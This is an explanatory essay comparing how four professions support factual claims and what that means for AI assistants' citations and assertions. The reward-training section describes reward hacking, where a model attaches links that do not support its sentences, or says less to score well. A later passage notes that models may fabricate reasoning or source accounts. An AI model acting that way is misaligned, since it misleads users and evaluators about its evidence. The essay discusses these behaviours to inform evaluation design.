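# Backing claims with evidence: what AI systems can take from journalism, law, intelligence analysis and science

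## How four professions back their claims, and how an AI system comes to make one

Journalism, law, intelligence analysis and science each have written rules about the support a factual claim needs before other people rely on it. Journalists have codes of ethics and house rules on sourcing, courts have a law of evidence, intelligence agencies have analytic standards, and scientific journals have checklists for reporting research. AI assistants now make factual claims to the public and to members of all four professions, so the developers who train them and the auditors who examine them have to decide how far AI systems should follow these practices.

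In an invented case, a resident asks an AI assistant why the town's bridge is shut. The assistant answers that inspectors found cracks in two girders in March and that the bridge will probably reopen in autumn. The answer is based on four documents: the inspectors' report, a local newspaper's story that quotes the report, and two websites that copied the story.

An atomic claim is the smallest piece of a text that a reader can check as true or false by itself. This short answer contains at least five: that inspectors found cracks, that the cracks were in girders, that there were two such girders, that the finding dates from March, and that the bridge will probably reopen in autumn. Any of these can be false while the rest are true, for example if there were three cracked girders. The answer also implies a claim it never states. Because it responds to a "why" question, the resident will take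 the cracks to be the reason for the closure, and a checker who looks only at the words could miss that claim.

### Four rule books

The usual reference in American journalism is the Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014). It makes individual journalists responsible for verifying information before releasing it, identifying sources clearly and correcting mistakes promptly, and its preamble bases these duties on public enlightenment. The Society describes the code as a guide rather than a set of rules, and says that it cannot be legally enforced because the First Amendment protects freedom of the press.

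Employers are the main enforcers of such norms. The Associated Press, a news agency whose stories other outlets reprint, ordinarily requires more than one source when the sources are anonymous. In November 2022 it retracted a report, based on a single unnamed American official, that Russian missiles had struck Poland, and it dismissed a reporter who had worked on the story. Libel suits are another risk, and in Britain the regulator Ofcom can fine broadcasters for news that falls short of "due accuracy".

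The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2024) sets out the rules for United States federal courts as of December 1, 2024. The rules have the force of law. Congress enacted them in 1975, and the Supreme Court prescribes most amendments. Judges apply them mostly when a party objects, and a party that wants to complain on appeal about wrongly admitted evidence must ordinarily have objected at the time and given the ground. Enforcement therefore depends largely on the opponent, who has the strongest motive to find a weak claim. If evidence breaks the rules, the jury usually never hears it. A witness who willfully testifies under oath to something material that they do not believe commits perjury, for which the U.S. Code (2024) provides a fine, up to five years in prison, or both.

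Rule 102 lists finding the truth as one aim of the evidence rules, alongside a just determination, fairness and avoiding needless expense and delay. The rules sometimes exclude a relevant fact to serve other aims. Suppose a driver was hurt on the bridge in February and sues the town. Under Rule 407, the driver may not use the later repair of the girders to prove that the town had been negligent. The common justification is that owners would otherwise put off repairs.

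Judges have not settled how these rules apply to AI. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, has studied the question for three years. Its proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability tests for expert opinion to AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. In May 2026 the committee redrafted the proposal, recommended no action on it for now and planned further study.

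American intelligence analysts work under directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces the standards in these directives to the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, after which Congress passed a 2004 law requiring someone to be responsible for the quality of finished analysis. The main result is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. It requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and produced with proper tradecraft. The fifth requirement is divided into nine "tradecraft standards", including ones on describing sources and expressing uncertainty. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated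 Analytic Products*, or Directive 206, governs citations.

Intelligence agencies enforce their standards administratively. Each agency evaluates its own finished products against the standards, ODNI runs a review across all the agencies and prepares the findings for Congress, and an ombuds hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. Directive 203 names no penalty for an analyst who falls short. The analysis is meant to advise policymakers, and McMahon cites Mark Lowenthal, a former CIA assistant director, for the view that it should reduce their uncertainty without making their decisions for them.

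Both directives remain on the official list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, which carries a notice that intelligence policies are being reviewed against executive direction. Technical amendments to Directive 203 since 2015 have added annual training and strengthened the ombuds, while the provisions on AI have come in separate documents. Federal News Network reported that a December 2024 standard covers how analysts should cite AI-generated material. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Directive 505, keeps staff responsible and accountable for analysis they derive with the help of AI, and requires that they be able to challenge or reject what a system produces. The system must also be auditable and, where relevant, built so that analysts using it can meet Directives 203 and 206.

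Science has no single code of this kind, but medical research comes close with its reporting guidelines. CONSORT, which researchers and journal editors revised in 2025, lists 30 items that the report of a randomized trial should contain. PRISMA, from 2020, lists 27 for systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the research on a question. Both are meant to ensure that reports give other researchers enough detail to judge the work, repeat it or pool it with other results, so a badly designed trial can satisfy CONSORT if its report describes the design fully. Journals enforce the guidelines, often by asking for a completed checklist with the manuscript, though they vary in how closely they read it. An author who ignores the guideline risks rejection or a demand for revision. A journal may later retract a paper, but usually for more serious faults than a missing item.

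The bridge shows how these purposes differ. A reporter who has the inspection report can publish that afternoon and correct the story the next day if a figure proves wrong. A court hearing the injured driver's claim has months, and needs to reach a result in a way that both sides can regard as fair. An analyst advising a transport minister has to estimate how likely the possible reopening dates are, even though nobody knows the date, because the minister has to plan detours. An engineer who writes up the cracks for a journal cares less about this bridge than about whether another team could measure cracks elsewhere in the same way.

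Journalism and intelligence analysis also treat urgency differently. The Society of Professional Journalists holds that speed never excuses inaccuracy. Directive 206 lets an agency send out an urgent product without full sourcing if it reissues the product with sources within 30 days. The directive also has agencies remove the sourcing from anything intended for public release. This makes sense for citations meant for officials with clearances, but it would defeat the purpose of citing sources in a newspaper.

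Any of these people might ask an AI assistant the question about the bridge in identical words, so the assistant cannot adopt any one profession's rule book in full. It might be able to adopt individual norms, depending on how it generates its sentences.

### How a language model produces a factual sentence

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. To write a sentence, the system picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

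P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × P(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens in order.

The probabilities come from training on a large body of text. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make that token more probable. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the text continued with "girders" and the model had given that word a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.69. If the model had given it one in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. The penalty depends on what people wrote, not on whether it was true. If the newspaper misread the inspectors' report and two websites copied the mistake, the wrong version appears three times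 in the training text and the right one once, unless the developers have filtered out the duplicates.

If the assistant answers from training alone, and the bridge closed after its training text was collected, it can still produce a plausible answer. Bridges often close because inspectors find cracks, so the assistant may say that this happened here, whether or not any inspector visited this bridge. The answer might be right, but a fluent and specific sentence is no evidence that it is based on a document. Developers can train a model to decline such questions or to flag a guess, with partial success.

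With retrieval, the system turns the resident's question into a search query, a search engine returns pages or passages, and software adds them to the model's input beside the question. The next-token probabilities then also depend on the retrieved text, so if the inspectors' report is there, "two girders" becomes far more probable than "three". Current assistants often repeat the cycle, reading some results, writing out intermediate reasoning and searching again before they answer. The model's training still influences the answer, and a single sentence can mix learned and retrieved information. In many systems the model also generates the citations token by token, like the rest of the answer, while in others a separate program matches finished sentences to pages. Neither method guarantees that the cited page supports the sentence.

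This is awkward for people who work under analytic standards. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from a US Air Force intelligence staff, notes that identical inputs can produce different outputs and that a model may invent sources. It also calls the ability to summarize large holdings too useful to ignore. The staff wanted to know how anyone could verify that such a system complies with Directive 203. Answering that requires a way to score what the system writes.

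### Rewards, judges and audits

Scores already play a large part in how assistants come to behave as they do. After the first stage of training, developers usually add reward-based training (reinforcement learning). The model produces answers to a question, something assigns each answer a number, the reward, and the procedure adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A common version of the goal is to maximize

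E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to question x, and E is its average over questions and answers. The second term measures how far the model in training, π, has drifted from the starting model, π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

Suppose the model produces four answers about the bridge, and the scorer checks only whether every sentence carries a citation. The first answer is correct and cites the inspectors' report. The second makes the same statements but cites the town council's home page, which does not mention the bridge. The third is correct but cites nothing, and the fourth declines to answer. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5. In a widely used variant of the method, training strengthens answers in proportion to their distance above the average and weakens those below it. Training therefore strengthens the first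 two answers equally, although only the first cites a source that supports it. Over many questions, the model becomes more likely to attach links, but training does not favor links that support the sentence. This is an example of reward hacking, in which the score rises without an improvement in what it was meant to measure. If the scorer opens and reads each link, the second answer's score drops to 0, the average falls to 0.25, and training strengthens only the first answer.

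People can grade answers, but a training run may need scores for hundreds of thousands of them. A simple program can confirm that a link works or that a quotation appears word for word on the page. For anything that requires understanding, developers increasingly use a judge model, a language model that grades the output of another. The judge receives the question, the answer, perhaps the cited pages, and written instructions such as "for each atomic claim, decide whether the page supports it". It returns verdicts that software converts into a number. Judges are fast and cheap, but they make errors, and training will reward answers that benefit from those errors. If a judge tends to favor long answers, the model in training will drift toward longer answers.

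The same property can be a training target or an audit criterion. A training target is a property that developers score during training, and the scores change the model. An audit criterion is a property that an examiner measures in a finished system's output, and the result changes nothing until a person acts on it. One such property is "each cited page supports its sentence". As a training target, it has to produce a score for every answer, and the model's behavior shifts toward whatever earns a high score. As an audit criterion, graders can check it on a few hundred answers, spending an hour on each. The audit result keeps most of its value as evidence only as long as the developers don't train on the same measurement.

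Intelligence agencies use the same standards to audit finished work and to train analysts. Reviewers rate finished products against Directive 203, and under the directive the results go into analysts' training materials. But analysts learn from explanations and examples, and usually understand what the criteria are for. Reward-based training adjusts a model using only the score, so the model can learn to habitually exploit a loophole that a conscientious analyst would not use.

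### When a norm can be operationalized

Operationalizing a norm means turning it into a measurement that someone can carry out. How well that works for an AI system depends on four properties.

A grader can pass "two girders" if the answer links to the inspectors' report, but can't tell from the output alone whether the report led the model to write "two", because the same words could have come from training or from one of the copied stories. Similarly, objectivity, the first of ODNI's five standards, covers analysts' awareness of their own assumptions, and a finished page gives only indirect evidence of that. McMahon, who asked what an AI tool would need to meet Directive 203, took up only two of the nine tradecraft standards, partly because they lent themselves to basic testing. The choice is sensible, but it leaves open whether the other seven matter less or are only harder to measure.

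The time a check takes also matters, more for training targets than for audits. A judge model can check one sentence against one linked page in seconds, but a person may need a morning to establish that the two websites copied the newspaper. That is practical for an auditor checking a sample, but too slow for a training run.

Graders also have to agree, beyond the agreement that chance would produce. A standard measure is Cohen's kappa,

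κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which two graders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose that two graders each check 100 atomic claims, each marks 90 as supported, and they agree on 90 of the 100. That sounds excellent. But two graders who handed out 90 approvals at random would agree on about 82, so κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is middling. Of the ten claims that each grader rejected, only five are the same claims. Since the rejections are what an audit is for, the raw figure of 90 percent flatters the standard. Some of the disagreement may arise before anyone judges anything, if one grader counts the unstated claim that the cracks caused the closure and the other does not.

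Last, the measurement should be hard to game. People also game such measures. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief warns that analytic tradecraft can become a performative bureaucratic exercise, cut off from the mission it was meant to serve. A model trained on a strict sourcing score can game it more easily, by saying less. "The bridge is shut" is fully supported but useless to a resident standing in front of the barrier. Under Directive 203, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments just to lower their risk of being wrong. Training needs a similar safeguard, such as a second reward for answering the question.

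A norm that is expensive to apply may still make a sound audit criterion, and one that a model can easily game is usually safer to use in an audit than in training. Some norms, such as the law against perjury, fail at the outset, and better graders would not help. Perjury depends on whether the witness believed the statement, so a transcript alone cannot establish it, even if every line proves false. Before anyone can apply such a norm to the assistant's sentence about the girders, they need to determine what, if anything, takes the place of the witness's belief.

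## Whether an AI system can be held to a norm of assertion

Perjury law ties a statement to what the witness believes. Philosophers have proposed other requirements for making a claim, some of which do not include belief. The assistant's sentence about the girders is an assertion in the loose sense that it presents something to the resident as true. Philosophers usually use the word more strictly, for an act that makes the speaker answerable to rules, and they disagree about whether an AI system can perform one.

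### The candidate norms and a lucky guess

Suppose the assistant answers from training that ended before the bridge closed, and guesses, "Inspectors found cracks in two girders." The sentence happens to be true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* surveys the norms that could apply. The simplest is the truth norm, which requires speakers to assert only what is true. A lucky guess satisfies it, which most people find hard to accept. Defenders answer that a speaker can comply with a rule by accident and deserve no credit for it. Critics reply that if the credit depends on having good grounds, the norm itself should include them.

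Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm is stricter, allowing people to assert only what they know. The guess fails, since a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge. One argument for the norm comes from lotteries. A friend who has not seen the result of a large, fair lottery tells you that your ticket did not win. The friend is almost certainly right, yet the remark seems improper, however many tickets were sold. If that judgment is sound, a high probability based on general patterns does not entitle anyone to make an unqualified claim about a particular case. A language model answering from training alone often has little else to go on. But several philosophers reject the judgment, and others explain it without the knowledge norm.

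Jennifer Lackey requires less than knowledge. Lackey holds that a speaker should assert a claim only if it is reasonable for the speaker to believe it, and only if the speaker asserts it at least partly for that reason. The guess fails this norm too, because facts about bridges in general give some reason to suspect cracks but no reason to say two girders. Lackey and Williamson disagree about cases where good evidence is misleading. If three girders are cracked but a misprint in the inspectors' report says two, an assistant that retrieves the report and repeats "two" violates the truth and knowledge norms but satisfies Lackey's.

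Lackey's norm also allows a speaker to assert something without believing it. In Lackey's example, Stella, a teacher and firm creationist who recognizes that the evidence favors evolution, tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey thinks Stella speaks properly. This makes the norm convenient for examining an AI system, because the examiner can check whether the documents in the model's input made a claim reasonable without deciding whether the model believes anything.

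Other philosophers think the rules of assertion govern what happens after someone makes a claim. For Charles Sanders Peirce, someone who asserts a claim becomes liable to social or moral penalties if it proves false, unless they have a good excuse. Robert Brandom adds that the speaker must defend the claim against legitimate challenges, and that listeners may rely on whatever follows from it. The speaker can escape the duty to defend the claim only by withdrawing it or, sometimes, by passing the duty on to the person whose word they relied on. Peirce's version would not penalize the lucky guess, because it is true, but Brandom's would require the speaker to defend it if the resident asked, "How do you know?"

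An assistant that can search only after it has answered would now look for support, find the inspectors' report and cite it. That seems to meet Brandom's duty to provide adequate grounds on request, but it does not meet Lackey's condition, because the report played no part in producing the sentence. The two views therefore conflict on whether the common practice of attaching sources to a finished answer is enough.

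Experiments on ordinary speakers have produced conflicting results. In a study by John Turri, Maria's inventory lists a 1990 Rolex that she does not own, and most participants said that she should not tell a guest she has one. This result favored norms that require truth. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel then pointed out that Maria knew the inventory was sometimes wrong, and that Turri had asked what she "should" say instead of what she was permitted to say. When they changed both features, most participants accepted the false but well-grounded statement. Markus Kneer also found that people accept such statements, but that they do not think a hunch is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the latest studies favor a justification norm like Lackey's but do not settle the matter. Professional practice also supports such a norm, since an editor will usually forgive a reporter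 who relied on a good document that proved wrong sooner than one who guessed correctly.

### The argument from sanctions

All of this assumes that the norms apply to the assistant in the first place. An influential argument holds that they do not:

1. Norms govern assertion, so an utterance to which no such norm applies is not an assertion.
2. A norm applies only to a speaker whom others can sanction for breaking it.
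3. Nobody can sanction an AI system.
4. Therefore, an AI system cannot assert anything.

The first premise allows for bad assertions. A liar breaks the norm but still asserts something, which is why others can blame the liar. But on this premise, there is no assertion without a norm in force, just as people who push chess pieces around with no rules in force are not playing chess. Someone could reject the premise by defining assertion without norms, for example as the outward sign of a judgment, as Gottlob Frege did. The question would then be whether the model can make judgments.

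The second premise is more contentious. Some philosophers think that a norm applies to speakers who understand it or intentionally commit to it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, instead defend the sanction condition, arguing that assertion is a social practice. Sanctions here include penalties much milder than fines or prison, such as no longer being believed. A dying person who names their killer seems to be a counterexample, because they have surely asserted something even though a loss of trust can no longer hurt them. The likely answer is that the condition concerns the kind of speaker, and the dying person is still the kind to whom credibility can matter.

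Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, break the sanction condition into three parts. Listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Chatbots meet the first part, because users can learn how reliable a given system is. Some may also meet the second, because developers have trained them on people's assessments of their answers. By Butlin and Viebahn's account, all chatbots fail the third. Nothing is bad for a system that has no interests, and to have interests it would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

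To show why interests matter, they imagine a thermometer with a feedback button. People press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to people tracking its accuracy, yet it seems absurd to say that anyone has sanctioned it. The example is uncomfortably close to reward-based training, in which low scores also lead to changes in the model's parameters. Calling a low reward a "penalty" does not show that the model has lost anything.

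Butlin and Viebahn also require that the system's outputs have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that their purpose is to be true or informative. A model trained only to predict the next token fails this requirement, because the purpose of its outputs is only to be probable. A model that developers have further trained to be correct, or to stay within its sources, may meet it. The best candidates for assertion are therefore systems trained for accuracy, but on this view even those do not qualify, because they have nothing to lose.

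Williams and Bayne accept most of these observations but draw a different conclusion. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" The toddler only partly understands the words, has a shaky grasp of what other people know, and does not care about a reputation for accuracy, but is on the way to making assertions. They call this stage proto-assertion and place chatbots in it. On their view, a system that meets part of the sanction condition is partway to assertion, whereas Butlin and Viebahn would say that it fails the condition.

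The thermometer is a problem for this reply because it meets the same parts of the condition as a chatbot. It too might then count as a proto-asserter, which would make the category trivial. Williams and Bayne answer that assertion has many other features, which the thermometer lacks. The thermometer cannot explain or defend a reading, does not switch between stating, asking, warning and telling stories, and has no internal states resembling beliefs. There is some evidence that language models do have such states. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in the internal activity of two models that tracked whether a statement was true, and pushing the activity along those directions made the models treat false statements as true. Williams and Bayne think that if engineers added all these features to the thermometer, the intuition that it could not assert anything would weaken.

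This is a fair answer to the charge of triviality, but it gives little help to someone who has to apply a norm. Carers correct a toddler who calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur, but they don't hold the toddler responsible for misinforming anyone. If chatbots are in a similar position, it makes sense to correct them but not to blame them. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel reject the category because they doubt that anything can be only partly a speech act. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, would go further in the other direction and revise the concept of assertion, which they consider too closely modeled on humans. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever never supply the revised theory.

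### Quasi-assertion

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller propose the term "quasi-testimony", or quasi-assertion, for certain machine outputs. An output qualifies if the machine's designers built it to produce the output in a way that sufficiently resembles testimony, and if the output conforms to an epistemic norm derived from, or similar to, the one for human speakers. They ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, even though passengers learn the same thing from both.

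The idea of quasi-assertion avoids questions about belief and interests, but it also covers the output of very simple devices, such as the date stamp on a digital photograph. A false or baseless assertion is still an assertion, but the definition, if read literally, excludes any output that fails to conform to the norm. A lucky guess would then not violate the norm, because the norm would not apply to it. This is a problem for an auditor, who needs a norm that outputs can break.

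Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, raises a different objection to the proposal. In the central cases, Almotahari argues, people pass on knowledge by cooperating, and a cooperative speaker has "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the listener is trying to find out, and to act on it. In a joint activity, this respect must be mutual. We do not owe it to language models, so they cannot have it toward us. They are therefore not cooperative speakers and cannot assert. This is also a problem for quasi-assertion, because if it depends on cooperation, models cannot do it either, and if it does not, it is a different way of passing on knowledge from the human one.

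A reader who is unsure whether people owe models anything will not accept the step this argument depends on. Even if the argument succeeds, the resident may still learn from the model why the bridge is shut. Almotahari allows that models might be more like reliable clocks, from which people find things out without being told. Clocks have standards too, and a stopped clock fails them even if it happens to show the right time when someone looks, as does a lucky guess.

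### What models make of the norm

One argument for treating chatbots as proto-asserters is that their behavior largely fits the norms of assertion, which suggests that they implicitly grasp those norms. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested part of this argument in *Assertion and Belief*, using Moore's paradox. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that asserting the first half represents the speaker as believing it, which the second half denies.

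The study tested 12 models, 11 open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5, on sentences built from 200 simple propositions such as "The side gate is closed". Each proposition appeared with a Moorean ending ("but I don't believe that"), a harmless one ("but that's okay") and a contradictory one ("but it isn't"). The models were told that a speaker named Robin had sincerely made the statement, and were asked whether it made sense. Overall, they ranked the Moorean sentences between the harmless and the contradictory ones, as people do, and rewording the sentences made little difference.

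In a second test, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then adds, "but I don't believe that." Reading aloud is not asserting, so the combination should no longer sound odd. The share of answers accepting the Moorean sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they did not. For the harmless sentence, the rises were only 6 and 15 points. The models were therefore responding to the difference between asserting and reciting, not just to a familiar string of words.

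To find out what lay behind these judgments, Zheng and colleagues then had each model rate how likely Robin would be to say various sentences in 12 situations, and separately how likely each situation was, given what Robin had said. The two sets of ratings should match if a model reasons about speakers, but mostly they did not. With reasoning switched on, models rated some situations as ones in which Robin would never say the Moorean sentence, yet when told that Robin had said it, they rated 27 to 58 percent of those same situations as possible, depending on the model family. Two of the model families also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

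The ratings also showed which norm the models attribute to a speaker. Suppose Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but cannot believe it. Nearly all the models predicted that Robin would say it is not safe. For three of the four model families, the ratings fitted a belief norm, "assert only what you believe", better than a justification norm. Stella the teacher, like a competent analyst, would assert what the evidence supports even if she did not believe it. The study concerns judgments about an imaginary person, so it does not show that the models' own answers put belief before evidence, and larger models may do better. It does suggest that developers who want a model to follow the evidence should train and test for that directly, rather than assume that it comes with knowledge of how assertion works.

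### Who answers for the sentence

Much of this dispute can stay unsettled, because the norm can apply to what a system says while the company that runs the system answers for it. Suppose a station loudspeaker announces that a footbridge is open when half its planks are missing, and a passenger falls. The passenger would sue the railway company, and the company could not defend itself by arguing that loudspeakers cannot assert. A court would ask whether the company had taken reasonable care over what it told the public.

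The comparison has a weak point, because someone at the railway chose the words of the recording, but nobody at an AI company chose or even saw the sentence about the girders. Philip Nickel, who compared machine speech to a child whose father has sent her to buy flour, thought that responsibility for such speech lies with "persons or companies, or with nobody at all". Williams and Bayne argue that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no clear equivalent of the father. The situation is different when an organization adopts a system's outputs as its own, as in Green and Michel's example of a police department that lets an AI system issue traffic fines. But a company can be responsible for a sentence it hasn't asserted, just as a manufacturer is responsible for a faulty brake that no employee intended to make. The company is responsible for how it built, tested and described the system. Courts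 are starting to work out the details in cases about invented citations and defamation.

Medical journals have a more definite rule. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, requires every author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Since 2023 it has said that chatbots should not be listed as authors, because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of a paper. The human authors must disclose their use of AI, check what it produced and take responsibility for it. The editors come close to accepting that nobody can sanction an AI system, but they still apply the norms to its sentences by making a person responsible for each one. ODNI's Directive 505 does the same for intelligence analysts who use AI.

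This solution depends on a person reading the text before anyone relies on it, but the resident at the barrier gets the answer from the assistant with no author in between. Two proposals try to set standards for that situation.

Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lukas Finnveden and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, suggested that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false where it should have been feasible for the system to recognize this. They chose this standard partly because it is easier to assess than lying, since nobody has to establish what the system believes or intends. Institutions would evaluate systems before release and judge their statements afterwards. An evaluator who saw only the lucky answer about the bridge might find nothing wrong with it. But a system that guesses about a thousand bridges will be wrong about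 most of them, so evaluators can detect guessing by testing many answers.

The main objection, which Evans and colleagues raise themselves, is that somebody has to decide what is false. Political interests could capture the institutions that do this and use them for censorship and propaganda. The danger is small when the question is how many of a bridge's girders are cracked, and much larger when it is who is to blame for the bridge's condition. This is a reason to start with claims that ordinary records can settle, although a body set up to judge those may later start judging other claims too.

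In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a Google DeepMind paper, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) put more weight on how a system reaches its claims. They define an epistemic agent by its behaviour, as a system that pursues goals such as acquiring information without sustained human input and changes what other people come to know. The definition does not depend on whether the system has justified beliefs. To be trustworthy, such an agent should be demonstrably competent, behave truthfully and with intellectual humility, and be falsifiable, which means that it presents its claims so that others can prove them wrong. On request, it should provide an audit trail of the evidence and tools it used, the weight it gave to conflicting sources, and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. This standard would expose a lucky guess even in a single answer, because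 an honest audit trail would contain no evidence for it.

An honest trail is hard to get. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning current models write out can be a plausible story made to fit an answer they had already reached. They also acknowledge that their proposal relies on advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which may not work on the largest systems. A model that guessed "two girders" could also make up an account of the records it used. The resident can't inspect the computation, but if the answer links to the inspectors' report, the resident can open it and check whether it mentions two girders.

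## Citing a source that supports the claim

A link to the inspectors' report helps the resident only if the report exists and contains what the assistant attributes to it. Readers of scientific papers have had the same problem for decades. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) quotes Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warning that the little reference numbers in medical texts "may be no more than the trappings of credibility".

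### Four properties of a citation

When people call a claim well sourced, they may mean that the source exists, that it supports the claim, that the claim is accurate, or that the speaker got the claim from that source. Researchers call the last of these citation faithfulness.

An assistant may cite an inspection report that doesn't exist. It may also cite a real report that doesn't support its claim, for example by linking to the report after "The bridge will probably reopen in autumn" when the report contains no reopening date. A source can also support a false claim. If inspectors found three cracked girders but a misprint in their report gives two, the report supports the claim "two girders". Finally, the assistant may guess "two girders" from its training, then search for a page and happen to find a correct report that confirms it. The claim is then accurate and the source supports it,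 but the assistant didn't use the report to produce the claim.

A claim can also be accurate without a source, or be drawn from a source that does not support it. For example, an assistant might misread a report that says "two inspectors examined the girders" and write "inspectors found cracks in two girders."

Anyone can judge support by reading the page, but checking accuracy may require visiting the bridge, and faithfulness can't be judged from the finished answer. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, adds the question of whether the source is good enough for the reader's purpose, which concerns the quality of the source rather than its link to the claim.

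### What each profession cites, and how precisely

Courts want the most precise citations. Under Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that asks for judgment without a trial must cite particular parts of the record for the facts it calls undisputed, and the judge need only consider the parts cited. In the injured driver's suit, a lawyer would cite the page and line of the inspector's testimony. If the lawyer cites the wrong page, the judge may disregard the fact, even if the right page is in the file.

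Intelligence analysts cite sources in endnotes, which ODNI's Directive 206 calls source reference citations. These endnotes cover the significant information on which the analysis depends and identify each document well enough for another reader with the right clearance to find it. Reporters usually don't attribute what they saw themselves or what everybody knows. For other information, they usually name the source in the sentence itself ("according to an inspection report") without a page number, so a reader who wants to check a figure has to obtain the report and search it.

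A reference in a medical journal normally points to a whole article and may come at the end of a sentence that makes three claims. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, advise authors to place each reference directly at the claim it supports. They also advise authors to read the papers they cite, which suggests that some cite papers they haven't read.

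AI assistants mostly cite sources the way journals do. They link to an entire web page after a sentence or paragraph, and the reader has to find the supporting passage.

### How often scientists cite correctly

Medical journals provide the best human baseline, because researchers have been checking the journals' references since 1985. They call it a "quotation error" when a reference does not support the author's claim, whether or not the author used quotation marks. An error is major when the source is unrelated to the claim. In one case, authors stated that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error leaves the meaning roughly intact, as when authors wrote "42 patients" but the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

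In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4 percent of references had some error and 11.9 percent had a major one. Their 2025 update, with 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations, put the estimates at 16.9 and 8.0 percent.

This apparent improvement comes from a change in the arithmetic. Papers cite each reference 1.56 times on average, and many studies had reported only the number of references. If checkers find 20 errors in a paper with 100 references, the error rate is 20 percent of references but about 13 percent of the 156 places where the paper cites them. For the update, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of citations wherever a study had left it out. The original 28 studies give 17.0 percent when recalculated in the same way. Baethge and Jergas found no trend in the error rate over about 40 years.

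The total also includes secondary citations, where an author cites a review article for a result that someone else discovered. These make up 5.3 percent of quotations. They deny credit to the original researchers, but the review may well support the claim. Human authors therefore probably cite a source that doesn't support their claim between 8 and 17 percent of the time. Outside medicine, *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, reports that 7.2 percent of 306 ecology citations checked did not support the claim at all.

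Checkers agree fairly well on what counts as an error, with an average kappa of 0.73 in the studies that reported one. Agreement on minor errors may be much worse, since the one study Jergas and Baethge found that reported it separately had a kappa of only 0.26. No study in the update counted claims that lacked a needed reference, so the baseline covers only the citations that authors made.

### Measuring support

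Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, gave the most widely used definition of support for AI systems. They call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if it meets two conditions. The system must provide some part P of a body of documents along with the statement s. And an ordinary listener must be willing to affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence

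"According to P, s"

where s has the meaning it would have at the time of the exchange. "The bridge is shut" may be attributable to a page today and not after the bridge reopens.

Before applying the test, graders have to work out what the statement means in context. If the resident asks about the girders and the assistant replies "Two of them are cracked", graders can't check the reply against a page until they know which girders it refers to. Rashkin and colleagues therefore had their trained graders decide first whether they could interpret a statement, and only then whether the source supported it.

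Some inferences remain hard to judge. Suppose a page gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a system states that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but to accept the claim a grader must know that those three films make up the trilogy, and not every grader does. The bridge answer has a similar problem if the report describes the cracks but doesn't mention the closure. "According to the report, the bridge is shut because of cracks" then fails the test, even if the connection seems obvious.

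Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth and source quality out of the definition, intending other measures to cover them. A sentence therefore meets the definition if its source supports it, even if the source is wrong.

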